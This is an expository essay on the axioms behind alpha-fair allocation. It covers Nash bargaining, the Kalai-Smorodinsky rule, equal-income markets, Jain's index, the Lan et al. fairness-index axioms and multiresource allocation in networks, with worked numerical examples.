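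On the two-link network, if each short flow has weight 1 and the long flow has weight w, the long flow's share is 1/(1 + (2/w)^(1/alpha)). Under proportional fairness (alpha = 1), this is w/(w + 2), which can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on w. The engineer who wants the long flow to run at 0.1 can set its weight to about 0.22, and the one who wants 0.49 can set it to about 1.92. They could therefore agree on proportional fairness and still have the same argument over the weight. With a weight of 2, the long flow gets half of each link at every alpha above zero, because its weight equals the combined weight of the two short flows it displaces.

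Without some rule for choosing the weights, the weighted formula excludes very little, and the allocation depends largely on who sets them. In the model of Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, users set the weights by deciding how much to pay. This reveals how much they want a higher rate, but people with more money can buy larger shares for less important traffic. A network operator could set the weights instead, but would then need a reason that users whose flows get lower weights could accept.

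Sometimes flows get unequal weights only because households are treated symmetrically. If a flow serves two households that split its rate equally, applying the unweighted formula to households gives the flow a weight of 2^alpha. A defender of symmetry can accept such weights and still reject giving a flow a higher weight just because of whose it is, a kind of favouritism that hardly anyone argues for openly.

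A more serious complaint is that symmetry applies regardless of why people's positions differ. Sakamoto (2020) imagines two people with the same abilities, environment and personality, one of whom is better off only because of working harder, and doubts whether society gains by narrowing that gap. Under symmetry, even reversing the gap makes the outcome no worse. If the harder worker has 20 and the other has 10, the two levels can be swapped without loss.

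Defenders usually answer that the numbers should already reflect whatever matters. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers need not be utilities in the ordinary sense and could instead measure each person's set of opportunities. By that measure, Sakamoto's two people are equally well placed from the start, so there is no gap to narrow or reverse.

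## Nash's axioms and the case for alpha equal to one

The six axioms for rankings leave alpha open, but an older set, which John Nash published in 1950 for two-person bargaining, leads to alpha = 1. The crucial axiom is individual scale invariance, which says that multiplying each party's utility by a different positive number doesn't change the agreement chosen.

### Nash's theorem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can gain by cooperating, but only if both consent. He infers their utilities from their preferences among gambles. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and a fair coin toss between two others, the sure outcome's utility for that person is halfway between the utilities of the other two. These preferences don't determine the zero or the unit of either person's utility scale, so Nash sets each person's zero at the fallback, which is what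 that person gets without an agreement, and leaves the units arbitrary.

Suppose Ann and Bob can share one unit of money and get nothing if they disagree. Ann's utility is her share, x, and Bob's is the square root of his share, √(1 − x). Bob is risk-averse and would give up an even chance of all the money for as little as a quarter of it for certain, while Ann would want at least half.

Nash looks for a rule that picks one outcome for every such problem and satisfies four axioms:

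- Efficiency: the parties never settle on an outcome if another would make both better off.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two utilities in any feasible pair gives another feasible pair, the parties get equal utilities.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen outcome remains available, the parties still choose it.
- Individual scale invariance: changing the unit of either person's utility does not change the agreement.

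Nash lists only the first three as assumptions about the bargain, because the fourth is already part of how he defines utility. The only rule that satisfies all four maximises the product of the two utilities. For Ann and Bob the product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when Ann gets 2/3. If Bob were as willing to take risks as Ann, they would split the money equally.

The proof starts by changing the units. At x = 2/3, Ann's utility is about 0.667 and Bob's is about 0.577. Dividing all of Ann's utilities by the first number and all of Bob's by the second turns this outcome into (1, 1), which still has the largest product available.

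Then no feasible pair can add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.5, 0.7) were feasible. A lottery with a one-in-ten chance of that pair, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have expected utilities of 1.05 and 0.97. Their product is about 1.02, which contradicts the assumption that 1 was the maximum. The same argument works for any pair with a sum above 2, if the lottery gives that pair a small enough chance.

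The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, symmetry would require equal utilities, and among those, efficiency would require (1, 1). The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the parties choose (1, 1) from it too. Changing back to the original units gives Ann her 2/3.

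Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's result still holds if efficiency is replaced by individual rationality, which here means that both parties must gain over the fallback. Allowing some waste therefore doesn't avoid the result. Suppose a rule gave two risk-neutral people 40 cents each out of a dollar. With only 80 cents to divide, every utility is four-fifths of what it was, so individual scale invariance requires 32 cents each. But 40 cents each is still available, so independence requires 40. A rule can avoid this conflict by wasting nothing or by leaving both people at the fallback, and individual rationality rules out the second.

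### The product as a ranking

Similarly, for rankings of positive utilities, the Pareto principle, continuity and individual scale invariance lead to a weighted product, and symmetry makes the weights equal. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this by taking logarithms. Multiplying a party's utility by b adds log b to its logarithm, so a ranking that doesn't change when each party's utility is multiplied by a different constant also doesn't change when a different constant is added to each logarithm.

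The ranking of two lists of logarithms then depends only on the difference between them for each party. d'Aspremont and Gevers use the fact that two improvements in a row make an improvement to show that a flat boundary separates changes for the better from changes for the worse. The slope of this boundary gives each party a fixed weight. With equal weights, the ranking compares sums of logarithms, which is the alpha-fair formula at alpha = 1.

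With symmetry, the shorter argument given earlier for the plain sum also works for the product, using division instead of subtraction. For example, dividing the first party's utility by 4 and the second's by 2 turns (8, 2) and (4, 4) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are equally good by symmetry. Neither proof needs separability, the Pigou-Dalton principle or a third party. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura developed a ranking of this kind, called the "Nash social welfare function". They set zero utility at a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone.

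When alpha is not 1, changing one party's unit changes the allocation. Multiplying Bob's utility by c multiplies his term in the formula by c^(1 − alpha), which has the same effect as changing his weight. At alpha = 1, multiplying his utility by c only adds a constant to the formula, so the allocation stays the same. The table shows Ann's share of the money when Bob's utility is in three different units.

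| Bob's utility | alpha = 0 | alpha = 1 | alpha = 2 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × √(1 − x) | 0.998 | 0.667 | 0.331 | 0.095 |
| √(1 − x) | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.618 |
| 10 × √(1 − x) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.885 | 0.990 |

Measuring Bob's utility in larger numbers gets him more money when alpha is below 1, because he appears to use money efficiently, and less when alpha is above 1, because he appears well off. At alpha = 1 the two effects cancel.

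### The comparisons that the axiom discards

Because of this cancellation, Chen and Hooker object, drawing on earlier work by Hooker, that the axiom discards comparisons needed to judge fairness. Suppose patients Ann and Bob share ten hours of treatment. Each hour adds seven days to Ann's life or one day to Bob's, and utility is the number of days added. The product rule gives them five hours each, so Ann gains 35 days and Bob gains 5. Ann would get all ten hours at alpha = 0 and about 2.7 hours at alpha = 2. People can argue about how the difference in benefit should affect the split, but under the product rule it has no effect. Ann and Bob would still get five hours each if an hour added a year to Ann's life.

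Individual scale invariance still allows one comparison between parties. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that it keeps each party's zero fixed, so a ranking can treat being at zero as meaning the same thing for everyone. This helps only if the zeros are comparable, for example if they represent each party's worst possible outcome.

A defender can also say that the axiom suits cases where the units have no common meaning. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a divide in bargaining theory between those who treat utilities as "meaningless numbers" and those who give them a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Nash's rule belongs to the first view, and rules that maximise the total or equalise gains belong to the second. If all we know about Ann and Bob is how each of them ranks gambles, we have nothing to replace the comparison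 that the axiom discards. But days of life and data rates do have common units, and the axiom requires us to ignore that.

Another defence is that Nash was not proposing a standard of fairness. *The Bargaining Problem* does speak of "fair bargains", but it explains symmetry as equal bargaining skill and describes the solution as what rational people should expect to gain. *Fair Bargains* quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who warned in 1992 that reading Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration is a misunderstanding. This defence protects the theorem but removes much of the support the theorem gives to alpha = 1 as an ethical standard.

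### What the parties get without an agreement

When the fallback isn't zero, the product rule multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose Ann and Bob are risk-neutral and have £100 to divide. If both would otherwise get nothing, they get £50 each. If Ann would get £40 without an agreement and Bob nothing, each gains £30, so Ann gets £70 and Bob £30.

That might be reasonable if Ann has a good outside offer. It is much less reasonable if she would get the £40 by taking it from Bob's shop, but the calculation is the same. Chen and Hooker conclude that rational bargaining from an unfair starting point can produce an unfair outcome, even if rational bargaining from a fair one always ends fairly.

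Kaneko and Nakamura's zero avoids rewarding threats, because it doesn't depend on what anyone could do alone. But it is a low zero, so it has the drawbacks described earlier. It also doesn't represent what happens if negotiations fail, so using it in an argument from bargaining requires further justification.

### Independence and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Nash defends independence by arguing that parties who would settle on a certain bargain anyway should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other bargains. That promise leaves them with the smaller set of options.

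The objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives is that options nobody chooses can still affect what people can reasonably demand. In an example by Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, two diners have to order the same dish to get a discount. One prefers steak and the other roast beef, and they might well settle on steak. Then the waiter mentions shrimp, which is the steak-lover's last choice and the other diner's first. Roast beef is now the natural compromise, though neither dish has changed. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) argues more generally that the axiom prevents a solution from properly reflecting shifts in bargaining power when the set of options shrinks.

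Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule from four axioms. It gives each party the same fraction of their best hope, which is the most they could gain over the fallback in a feasible agreement that leaves nobody below it. For Ann and Bob, the best hope is all the money, which gives either of them a utility of 1. Their fractions are equal when x = √(1 − x), so Ann gets about 0.618 of the money instead of 0.667. Multiplying Bob's utility by 10 also multiplies his best hope by 10, so changing his unit doesn't change the split under this rule either.

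The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule replaces independence with a monotonicity axiom, under which the other party should not lose if new options appear and the highest utility one party can reach stays the same. Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose two parties can reach utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) or (75, 75), or use lotteries among them. Nash's rule chooses (75, 75), which has the largest product. Now suppose (100, 70) becomes available. For any given utility of the first party, the second can get at least as much as before, and often more. But Nash's rule moves to (100, 70), and the second party drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties 75 before the change and about 76.9 after it.

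Chen and Hooker say that under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule nobody loses when the options expand, but this is true only if the most each person could receive stays the same. Suppose two people divide a dollar and the first may receive at most 60 cents. The rule divides the money in proportion to the most each could receive, 60 to 100, which gives them 37.5 and 62.5 cents. Removing the cap gives them 50 cents each, so the second person loses 12.5 cents.

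In this example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses (37.5, 62.5) over (50, 50) with the cap, and (50, 50) over (37.5, 62.5) without it. No single ranking of utility lists can produce both choices. Any rule that always picks the top option in a fixed ranking satisfies independence, and this includes every alpha-fair rule with alpha above zero. Rejecting the axiom therefore counts against all of them, not just alpha = 1.

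The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule keeps individual scale invariance, so it does not restore the missing comparisons between people's utilities. It can also favour people who are easy to help. Chen and Hooker note that it might bring patients with colds up to the same fraction of their potential health as patients with chronic kidney failure. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* describes the conflict between independence and monotonicity as a serious challenge, because each axiom singles out a different rule among the standard solutions.

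### Deriving the product from negotiation

Nash's solution can be defended without relying on independence, by modeling the negotiation itself. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the steps the players go through. Chen and Hooker cite later derivations by John Harsanyi, Ariel Rubinstein, and Binmore and colleagues.

In one version of Rubinstein's model, Ann and Bob take turns proposing a division. After each refusal, there is a 10 percent chance that talks break down and both get nothing. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as a 90 percent chance of making the next proposal. Ann's utility under Bob's proposal is therefore 90 percent of her utility under her own, and Bob's utility under Ann's proposal is likewise 90 percent of his utility under his own.

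These two conditions determine both proposals. Ann proposes to take 0.701 of the money, and Bob proposes that she take 0.631. Moving from Ann's proposal to Bob's multiplies her utility by 0.9 and divides his by 0.9, so the product of their utilities stays the same. The share with the largest product, 2/3, lies between the two proposals. With a 1 percent chance of breakdown, the proposals are 0.670 and 0.663. As the chance of breakdown goes to zero, the gap between them closes and both approach 2/3.

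The model explains why the unit of Bob's utility doesn't matter, since he compares only his own prospects. It also explains why he gets less money if he is averse to risk, because he is then more afraid of a breakdown. It doesn't show whether the result is fair. The outcome also depends on how the negotiation works. If delay makes an agreement worth less instead of risking a breakdown, and one party is more patient, the limiting outcome maximizes a weighted product that favours the patient party.

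### Equal incomes

A better argument for the fairness of the product rule comes from markets. If everyone has the same income in an artificial currency, and prices are set so that the goods just sell out when everyone buys what they like best, then nobody envies anyone else's purchases, because everyone could have afforded them. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) uses the known result that this division maximises the product of utilities when each person's utility is the sum of the values of the goods they receive.

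The result follows from how people spend. Each person has an income of 1 and spends it only on the goods that give them the most utility per unit of money, so their utility per unit of money equals their total utility, U. The price of a good is then its value to a buyer divided by U, which is also the rate at which log U rises as the buyer gets more of it. Since all buyers pay the same price, moving a little of the good between them leaves the sum of logarithms unchanged. Moving some to a person who didn't buy it wouldn't raise the sum either, because that person values it too little relative to their own U.

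The two-link network works the same way. If each flow has an income of 1 and each link costs 1.5 per unit of capacity, a short flow can afford a rate of 2/3. The long flow pays for both links, so it can afford 1/3. These are the proportionally fair rates. This approach still requires a comparison between the parties, but of their budgets instead of their utilities.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin compare this division with an "Egalitarian" rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the value they place on all the goods together, as far as efficiency allows. In their examples, the Egalitarian rule amounts to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule where everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose four people are dividing three goods. Three of them each want a different good and nothing else, and the fourth likes all three equally.

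| | Each single-minded person | Flexible person |
|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes (largest product) | 3/4 of one good | 1/4 of every good |
| Egalitarian rule | 1/2 of one good | 1/2 of every good |

Bogomolnaia and Moulin think the Egalitarian rule gives the flexible person too much, since that person is one of four equal owners but gets half of everything. They accept that the market division could be criticized for giving that person too little, because it doesn't reward flexibility at all.

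In this setting the product rule even does better than the Egalitarian rule on a form of monotonicity. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that, with additive utilities, extra goods never hurt anyone under the market division. In their counterexample for the Egalitarian rule, three people each get 60 percent of the value they place on three goods. A fourth good then arrives that only the second and third people want. Even if those two share all of it, each has only 56 percent of the value they place on all four goods. To equalise the fractions, the Egalitarian rule takes about 7 percent of the first person's good and gives it to the other two.

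The result for equal incomes extends beyond additive utilities to all homothetic preferences, which don't change when all quantities grow in proportion. But a person's utility has to double when their bundle doubles, and Bob's square root doesn't. If he and Ann had equal incomes and only money to divide, each would buy half of it. To get her 2/3, Ann would need twice Bob's income. The market argument therefore supports alpha = 1 for utilities that are proportional to quantities, such as data rates, but not for utilities that Nash would infer from attitudes to risk.

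### Tests of the axioms

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 60 male undergraduates, in three groups of ten pairs. Each pair sat face to face and received money only if they agreed how to divide it. The first group divided a dollar. The second did the same, but one player could receive no more than 60 cents. The third divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the rules make these predictions, in cents:

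| Task | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Max-min | All ten pairs agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| One dollar, first player capped at 60 cents | 50 and 50 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 chips | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

The second result supports independence, at least for this cap, and the third contradicts individual scale invariance. The players with the more valuable chips took only 20 of them, so that both earned the same amount. That reduced the pair's earnings from 90 cents to 80. Nydegger and Owen suggest that the students were comparing their gains, a comparison that has no meaning under the axiom.

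Only the third task could distinguish alpha = 1 from higher values, because every alpha above zero predicts an equal split in the other two. The third task's result matches max-min fairness in money. But the stakes were small, each player knew exactly what the chips were worth to the other, and equal pay is an obvious choice for two strangers. Students who saw only their own gains might have divided the chips equally.

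*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020) reports a later experiment with similar results. It found support for efficiency, symmetry, independence and monotonicity, but rejected scale invariance. Independence and monotonicity are compatible without individual scale invariance, since a rule that equalises gains satisfies both. When circumstances were highly unequal, a significant fraction of agreements still divided the money equally, even though this violated individual rationality by leaving someone with less than they would have had without an agreement.

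## The five axioms for fairness measures in communication networks

Network engineers have proposed five axioms for the fairness index, a number that measures how even an allocation is, whereas Nash's axioms concern the choice of an agreement and the six axioms for rankings concern which lists of utilities are better. The five axioms yield a family of indices, and alpha-fair welfare combines one of these with the total amount allocated. Below, x_i is the amount that user i receives, S is the total and n is the number of users.

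### Jain's index

*A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) requires a fairness index to work for any number of users, not depend on the unit, lie between 0 and 1, and respond to any change in the allocation. None of the indices then in use met all four requirements. The variance of $1, $3 and $5 is 4, but 40,000 in cents. The ratio of the smallest amount to the largest is 1/5 for both (1, 3, 5) and (1, 4, 5).

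Jain and colleagues' own index, now known as Jain's index, is the square of the total amount divided by n times the sum of the squared amounts, where n is the number of users. If $20 is split equally among 100 people, the index is 1. If ten of them get $2 each and the rest get nothing, it is 0.1. In general, splitting a resource equally among k of the n users gives k/n. Jain and colleagues noticed that other formulas also met their requirements, such as the r-th power of the average amount divided by the average of the r-th powers, for any r above 1. The same split then gives (k/n)^(r−1), and they chose r = 2 because it makes this equal to k/n.

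The index measures how evenly a quantity is shared, but whoever applies it must choose the quantity. Jain and colleagues list options including a user's data rate and that rate multiplied by the number of links crossed. On the two-link network, equal rates score 1 when the index is applied to the first quantity and 0.89 when it is applied to the second. The proportionally fair rates score 0.93 and 1, respectively.

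Engineers still widely use Jain's index to assess network allocation, load balancing and congestion control, according to *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026). It is less suitable as a goal, because maximising it can waste resources. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that giving a user more can lower the index. Suppose two users don't compete for resources, and one can receive at most 1 unit while the other can receive up to 10. Max-min fairness gives them (1, 10), which scores 0.60, but the index is highest at (1, 1), which leaves nine units idle.

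### Five axioms for an index

Lan, Kao and colleagues (2010), in *An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation*, asked which indices follow from general principles. They used five axioms:

- Continuity: the index is a continuous function of the amounts.
- Homogeneity: multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged. A single user has an index of 1 or −1.
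- Saturation: when all users get equal amounts, the ratio between the index for n + 1 users and the index for n users approaches 1 as n grows.
- Partition: if the users are split into two groups, the index for everyone is the index for the two group totals, multiplied by an average of the indices within the groups.
- Monotonicity: for two users sharing a fixed total, the index rises as the gap between them shrinks.

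The average in the partition axiom has the form g⁻¹(s_1 × g(f_1) + s_2 × g(f_2)), where f_1 and f_2 are the indices within the groups, s_1 and s_2 are weights that add up to 1, and g is a function called the generator. This is the ordinary average when g(y) = y and the harmonic average when g(y) = 1/y.

Jain's index multiplied by n satisfies the axiom when the average is harmonic and the weights are proportional to the squares of the group totals. For (1, 2, 3), suppose the first two users form one group and the third forms the other. The group totals are 3 and 3, which have a scaled index of 2. Within the groups, (1, 2) has a scaled index of 1.8 and the single user has 1. The weights are equal, so the harmonic average is about 1.286, and multiplying by 2 gives 2.57. If we group the second user with the third, the scaled index of the totals (1, 5) is about 1.385, the harmonic average is about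 1.857, and the product is again 2.57.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) note in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* that saturation is a technical condition. Six equal users form two equal groups of three, so the partition axiom makes their index the product of the indices for two equal users and for three. This rule alone would allow indices of 2 for two users, 5 for three and 10 for six. Saturation excludes such erratic values and leaves only powers of n. By the usual convention, n equal users have an index of n, or −n for indices that take negative values.

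If the generator is a power function, g(y) = |y|^β, and each group's weight is proportional to its total raised to the power 1 − β, the axioms give

f(x) = sign(1 − β) × [the sum over all users of (x_i/S)^(1 − β)]^(1/β)

Here sign(1 − β) is 1 if β is below 1 and −1 if β is above 1, so that a larger value always means a more even allocation. At β = 0 the formula is replaced by its limit, e raised to the entropy of the shares. Entropy is the sum of −p × log p over the shares p = x_i/S, and is a standard measure of how spread out they are.

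| β | Index | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 10, 100) | Three equal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | Total divided by the largest amount | 2.00 | 1.11 | 3 |
| −1 | Jain's index times n | 2.57 | 1.22 | 3 |
| 0 (limit) | e to the power of the entropy | 2.75 | 1.42 | 3 |
| 1/2 | Square of the sum of the square roots of the shares | 2.87 | 1.81 | 3 |
| 2 | Minus the square root of the sum of 1/share | −3.32 | −11.1 | −3 |
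| Towards ∞ | Minus the total divided by the smallest amount | −6 | −111 | −3 |

When β is below 1, the index can be read as an effective number of equal users. If k users split everything equally and the others get nothing, the index equals k for every such β. The property that led Jain and colleagues to choose r = 2 is therefore not unique to their index. Their other formulas also have it once they are raised to the power 1/(r − 1), which turns them into members of this family divided by n.

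All the indices in the table rate (1, 2, 3) as more even than (1, 10, 100), but they do not always agree. Wei (2025) asks in *Measure of Morality* which is worse for equality, (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1). Equalising the second would mean moving about half of the total, compared with about a fifth for the first, but in the first a single person bears the whole disadvantage. Either ranking, or a tie, is consistent with the axioms. Jain's index is 0.80 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so it rates the second as less even. The two tie at β = 2, and the first is less even for any higher β.

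### Separating evenness from the total

Each x_i is the user's share multiplied by S, so x_i^(1 − alpha) is (x_i/S)^(1 − alpha) multiplied by S^(1 − alpha). Alpha-fair welfare therefore splits into two factors:

W = [the sum over all users of (x_i/S)^(1 − alpha)] × S^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha)

The first factor is the absolute value of the index with β = alpha, raised to the power alpha, and depends only on the shares. The second factor depends only on the total. At alpha = 1 the split is a sum instead of a product, and the sum of log x_i equals the sum of the logs of the shares plus n × log S.

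On the two-link network with alpha = 2, the alpha-fair rates have a share factor of 9.24 and a total of 1.59. Equal rates have a share factor of 9 and a total of 1.5. W is negative when alpha is above 1, so a smaller share factor is better, and equal rates do better on evenness. But their total is smaller, and W is lower for equal rates (−6) than for the alpha-fair rates (−5.83).

Atkinson's measure of inequality uses the same separation. For the earlier incomes of 10 and 40, the equivalent equal income at alpha = 1 is 25 × 0.8 = 20, where 25 is the average income and 0.8 depends only on the shares.

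### The greatest weight on evenness

For alpha other than 1, raising the sum of x_i^(1 − alpha) to the power 1/(1 − alpha) gives a score that ranks allocations as W does. This score equals S × F, where F is the share factor raised to the same power. The more general score S × F^c gives evenness more weight than the alpha-fair formula does when c is above 1, and less when c is below 1. In these terms, Lan and colleagues proved that c = 1, the alpha-fair case, is the greatest weight at which the score always satisfies the Pareto principle.

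Lower weights are safe because the score equals (S × F)^c × S^(1 − c). If c is between 0 and 1, neither factor falls when somebody gains and nobody loses, and the score rises. If c is above 1, the second factor falls as the total S grows, and this can outweigh the rise in the first.

For example, at alpha = 2, (1, 1) scores 0.5 and (1, 10) scores 0.91 when c = 1. When c = 2, they score 0.125 and 0.075, so giving the second user nine extra units lowers the score, although the first user loses nothing. A weight only slightly above 1 causes the same problem at larger amounts. With c = 1.1, the second user's amount has to reach about 4,100 before the allocation ranks below (1, 1). For alpha above 1, two users are always enough to produce such a case. For alpha below 1, it can take many users, but a case exists for every c above 1.

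The theorem shows that the alpha-fair formula gives evenness the most weight the Pareto principle allows, but it gives no reason to choose that maximum. Someone could accept the evenness index for alpha = 2 and give it half that weight, which would assign the long flow on the two-link network about 0.35 of each link instead of 0.41. Every value of c from 0 to 1 respects the Pareto principle, so choosing among them requires a separate argument about how much the total matters.

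### In what sense a larger alpha is fairer

Lan and colleagues also use this theory to answer their question of what it means to call alpha = 3 fairer than alpha = 2. They interpret the claim as being about how much W rewards evenness relative to a larger total.

Suppose two users have 10 and 40 units. One change moves each user 1 percent of the way towards their average of 25, to 10.15 and 39.85. Another gives each user 1 percent more, for 10.1 and 40.4. At alpha = 0 the first change is worth nothing. At alpha = 1 it is worth about 0.56 times as much as the second, and at alpha = 2 about 1.1 times as much. The ratio approaches 1.5 as alpha grows.

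For small changes of this kind, the ratio is the ordinary average of the amounts divided by a weighted average, minus 1. The weights are x_i^(−alpha). For every unequal allocation, a higher alpha shifts weight towards the smaller amounts, which lowers the weighted average and raises the ratio.

This describes how W values a given allocation. The allocation chosen under a larger alpha need not be more even by every index or have a smaller total. Lan warns that alpha's role in trading fairness against throughput can be surprising, and cites *Counter-intuitive Behaviors in Networks under End-to-end Control*, a 2006 paper by Tang, Wang and Low. They found networks in which raising alpha raises the total, so max-min fairness can carry more traffic than proportional fairness. Earlier examples had all suggested that fairer allocations carry less.

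A chain of five flows, in which each neighbouring pair shares a link, shows how this can happen. The two inner links have a capacity of 1 and the two outer links 10. Giving the middle flow one more unit takes one unit from each of its neighbours, which frees one unit on each outer link for the flows at the ends. The total therefore rises by one unit.

| alpha | Middle flow | Each neighbour | Each end flow | Total | Jain's index |
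|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 0.439 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 9.35 | 20.35 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 9.41 | 20.41 | 0.468 |
| No bound (limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 20.50 | 0.464 |

At alpha = 1, the end flows are so large that their gains hardly count, and the losses of the two neighbours hold the middle flow down. Raising alpha further increases the middle flow because it is the smallest, and total traffic rises by under 1 percent as a side effect. Jain's index falls because it responds strongly to the growth of the two largest flows. Even this small gain in total traffic shows that raising alpha doesn't always reduce throughput.

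### Dropping homogeneity

Since a homogeneous index ignores the total, Lan and colleagues also construct a second set of axioms that captures efficiency. Without homogeneity, the index can include a power of the total:

f(x) × S^d

Setting d = 0 gives the original index. Setting β = alpha and d = (1 − alpha)/alpha gives the same ranking as alpha-fair welfare. For example, when alpha = 1/2, d is 1. Multiplying the square of the sum of the square roots of the shares by S then gives the square of the sum of √x_i. The number d has the same role as c above. Lan describes d as determining how the measure scales as throughput increases.

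These five axioms leave two numbers open, while the six axioms for rankings leave one. The six already include the Pareto principle. Adding it to the five narrows the range of d, but getting back to the alpha-fair family also requires choosing to give evenness as much weight as that range allows.

### How much the axioms assume

Lan and colleagues regard monotonicity as the only one of their five axioms that involves a value judgement. It applies only to two users, but partition extends its effect to larger networks. If two users in a larger network become more equal while their joint total stays the same, monotonicity raises the index for that pair. By partition, the index for the whole network then rises too, because the group totals and the index for the remaining users have not changed. Together, the two axioms have the same effect as the Pigou-Dalton principle.

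Partition also has ethical content. It rules out the Gini index, which adds up the gaps between all pairs of users and divides by n × S. The lists (1, 5, 6) and (2, 3, 7) have the same total and the same Gini index, 0.28. If a fourth user with 3 joins each list, partition requires the two larger lists to be equally even too. But their Gini indices are 0.28 and 0.25, because the fourth user's gaps to the other three differ between the lists. This repeats the dispute over separability, in which egalitarians argued that Carol's level should affect the choice between Ann's and Bob's options. Anyone who agrees with them has an ethical reason to reject partition.

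*The Landscape of Fairness* (2025) uses a stronger version of the axiom, called decomposability, under which the imbalance of a whole network equals the imbalance between groups plus the weighted imbalance within them. With four other axioms, this rule for combining groups leaves only one measure, the gap between the entropy of the shares and its maximum, so there is no β to choose.

It is hard to say what would justify one way of combining groups over another. Tsang and Shehadeh quote Chen and Hooker's doubt about how to judge whether the "rather abstract axiom of partition" suits a particular application. The axiom lets an engineer calculate the index for a large network from the indices of its parts, but that convenience is a weak reason for one user's treatment to count as more or less unfair.

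The objections to scale invariance discussed earlier also apply to homogeneity. Tsang and Shehadeh build a different class of measures whose axioms include translation invariance, which means that adding the same amount to everyone doesn't change the measure. Their class includes the sum of the gaps between all pairs. They see no general consensus on whether to measure fairness by relative or absolute differences.

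Lan and colleagues also assumed a power function as the generator and left open whether other functions would work. A short argument excludes nearly all of them, provided that the order of the users doesn't matter and the weights depend only on the ratio between the group totals. If we split every user into two, one receiving three quarters of the original amount and the other one quarter, the larger parts form a scaled copy of the original allocation, and so do the smaller parts. Partition and homogeneity then imply that the split multiplies both the index for the whole network and the index within any group by t, the index of (3, 1).

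So if two groups had indices of f_1 and f_2, the average of t × f_1 and t × f_2 must be t times the average of f_1 and f_2. Other ways of splitting the users give other values of t. This leads to the same functional equation as scale invariance did for sums of utilities, and the solutions are again powers and the logarithm, with the logarithm corresponding to β = 0. Alfréd Rényi's generalised entropies, which Lan lists among the precursors of the theory, come from similar axioms. For β below 1, the logarithm of the index is a Rényi entropy of the shares.

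Lan and colleagues also have doubts about the one value judgement they acknowledge, that equal shares are the fairest. Jain and colleagues had already allowed for exceptions by dividing each user's amount by what that user is entitled to. If one of two customers pays twice as much as the other, their index reaches 1 when that customer gets two thirds of the resource. In later work with Mung Chiang, Lan replaces monotonicity with a weaker axiom called starvation, under which giving everything to one of two users is no fairer than an equal split. The resulting formula has a separate weight for each user, and somebody has to choose and defend these weights, as with weighted alpha-fairness.

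### Several resources at once

The theory so far assumes that users share one kind of resource. In a data centre, a job needs processors, memory and bandwidth together, and different users need them in different proportions. *Multiresource Allocation* (Joe-Wong, Sen and colleagues, 2013) extends the framework to this case with two families of fairness functions. One applies the index to the number of jobs each user can run, and the other to each user's dominant share, the largest fraction that the user takes of any single resource.

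Suppose a data centre has 12 processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's jobs needs one processor and 3 gigabytes, and each of Bob's needs three processors and 1 gigabyte. Ann's dominant share per job is an eighth of the memory, and Bob's is a quarter of the processors. Either user can run a fraction of a job.

| Rule | Ann's jobs | Bob's jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness in jobs | 3 | 3 | 6 |
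| Max-min fairness in dominant shares | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Proportional fairness, by either measure | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In an earlier version of their work, Joe-Wong and colleagues note that a generalisation of max-min fairness to several resources may lose significant efficiency. In one example, max-min fairness in dominant shares completes a tenth fewer jobs than proportional fairness.

Proportional fairness gives the same allocation whether users are compared by number of jobs or by dominant share. Each user's dominant share is a fixed multiple of their number of jobs, and under individual scale invariance such multiples don't affect the result. At any other alpha the two measures can lead to different allocations, so the operator has to choose between them.

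## Deriving alpha-fairness from how allocations respond to capacity

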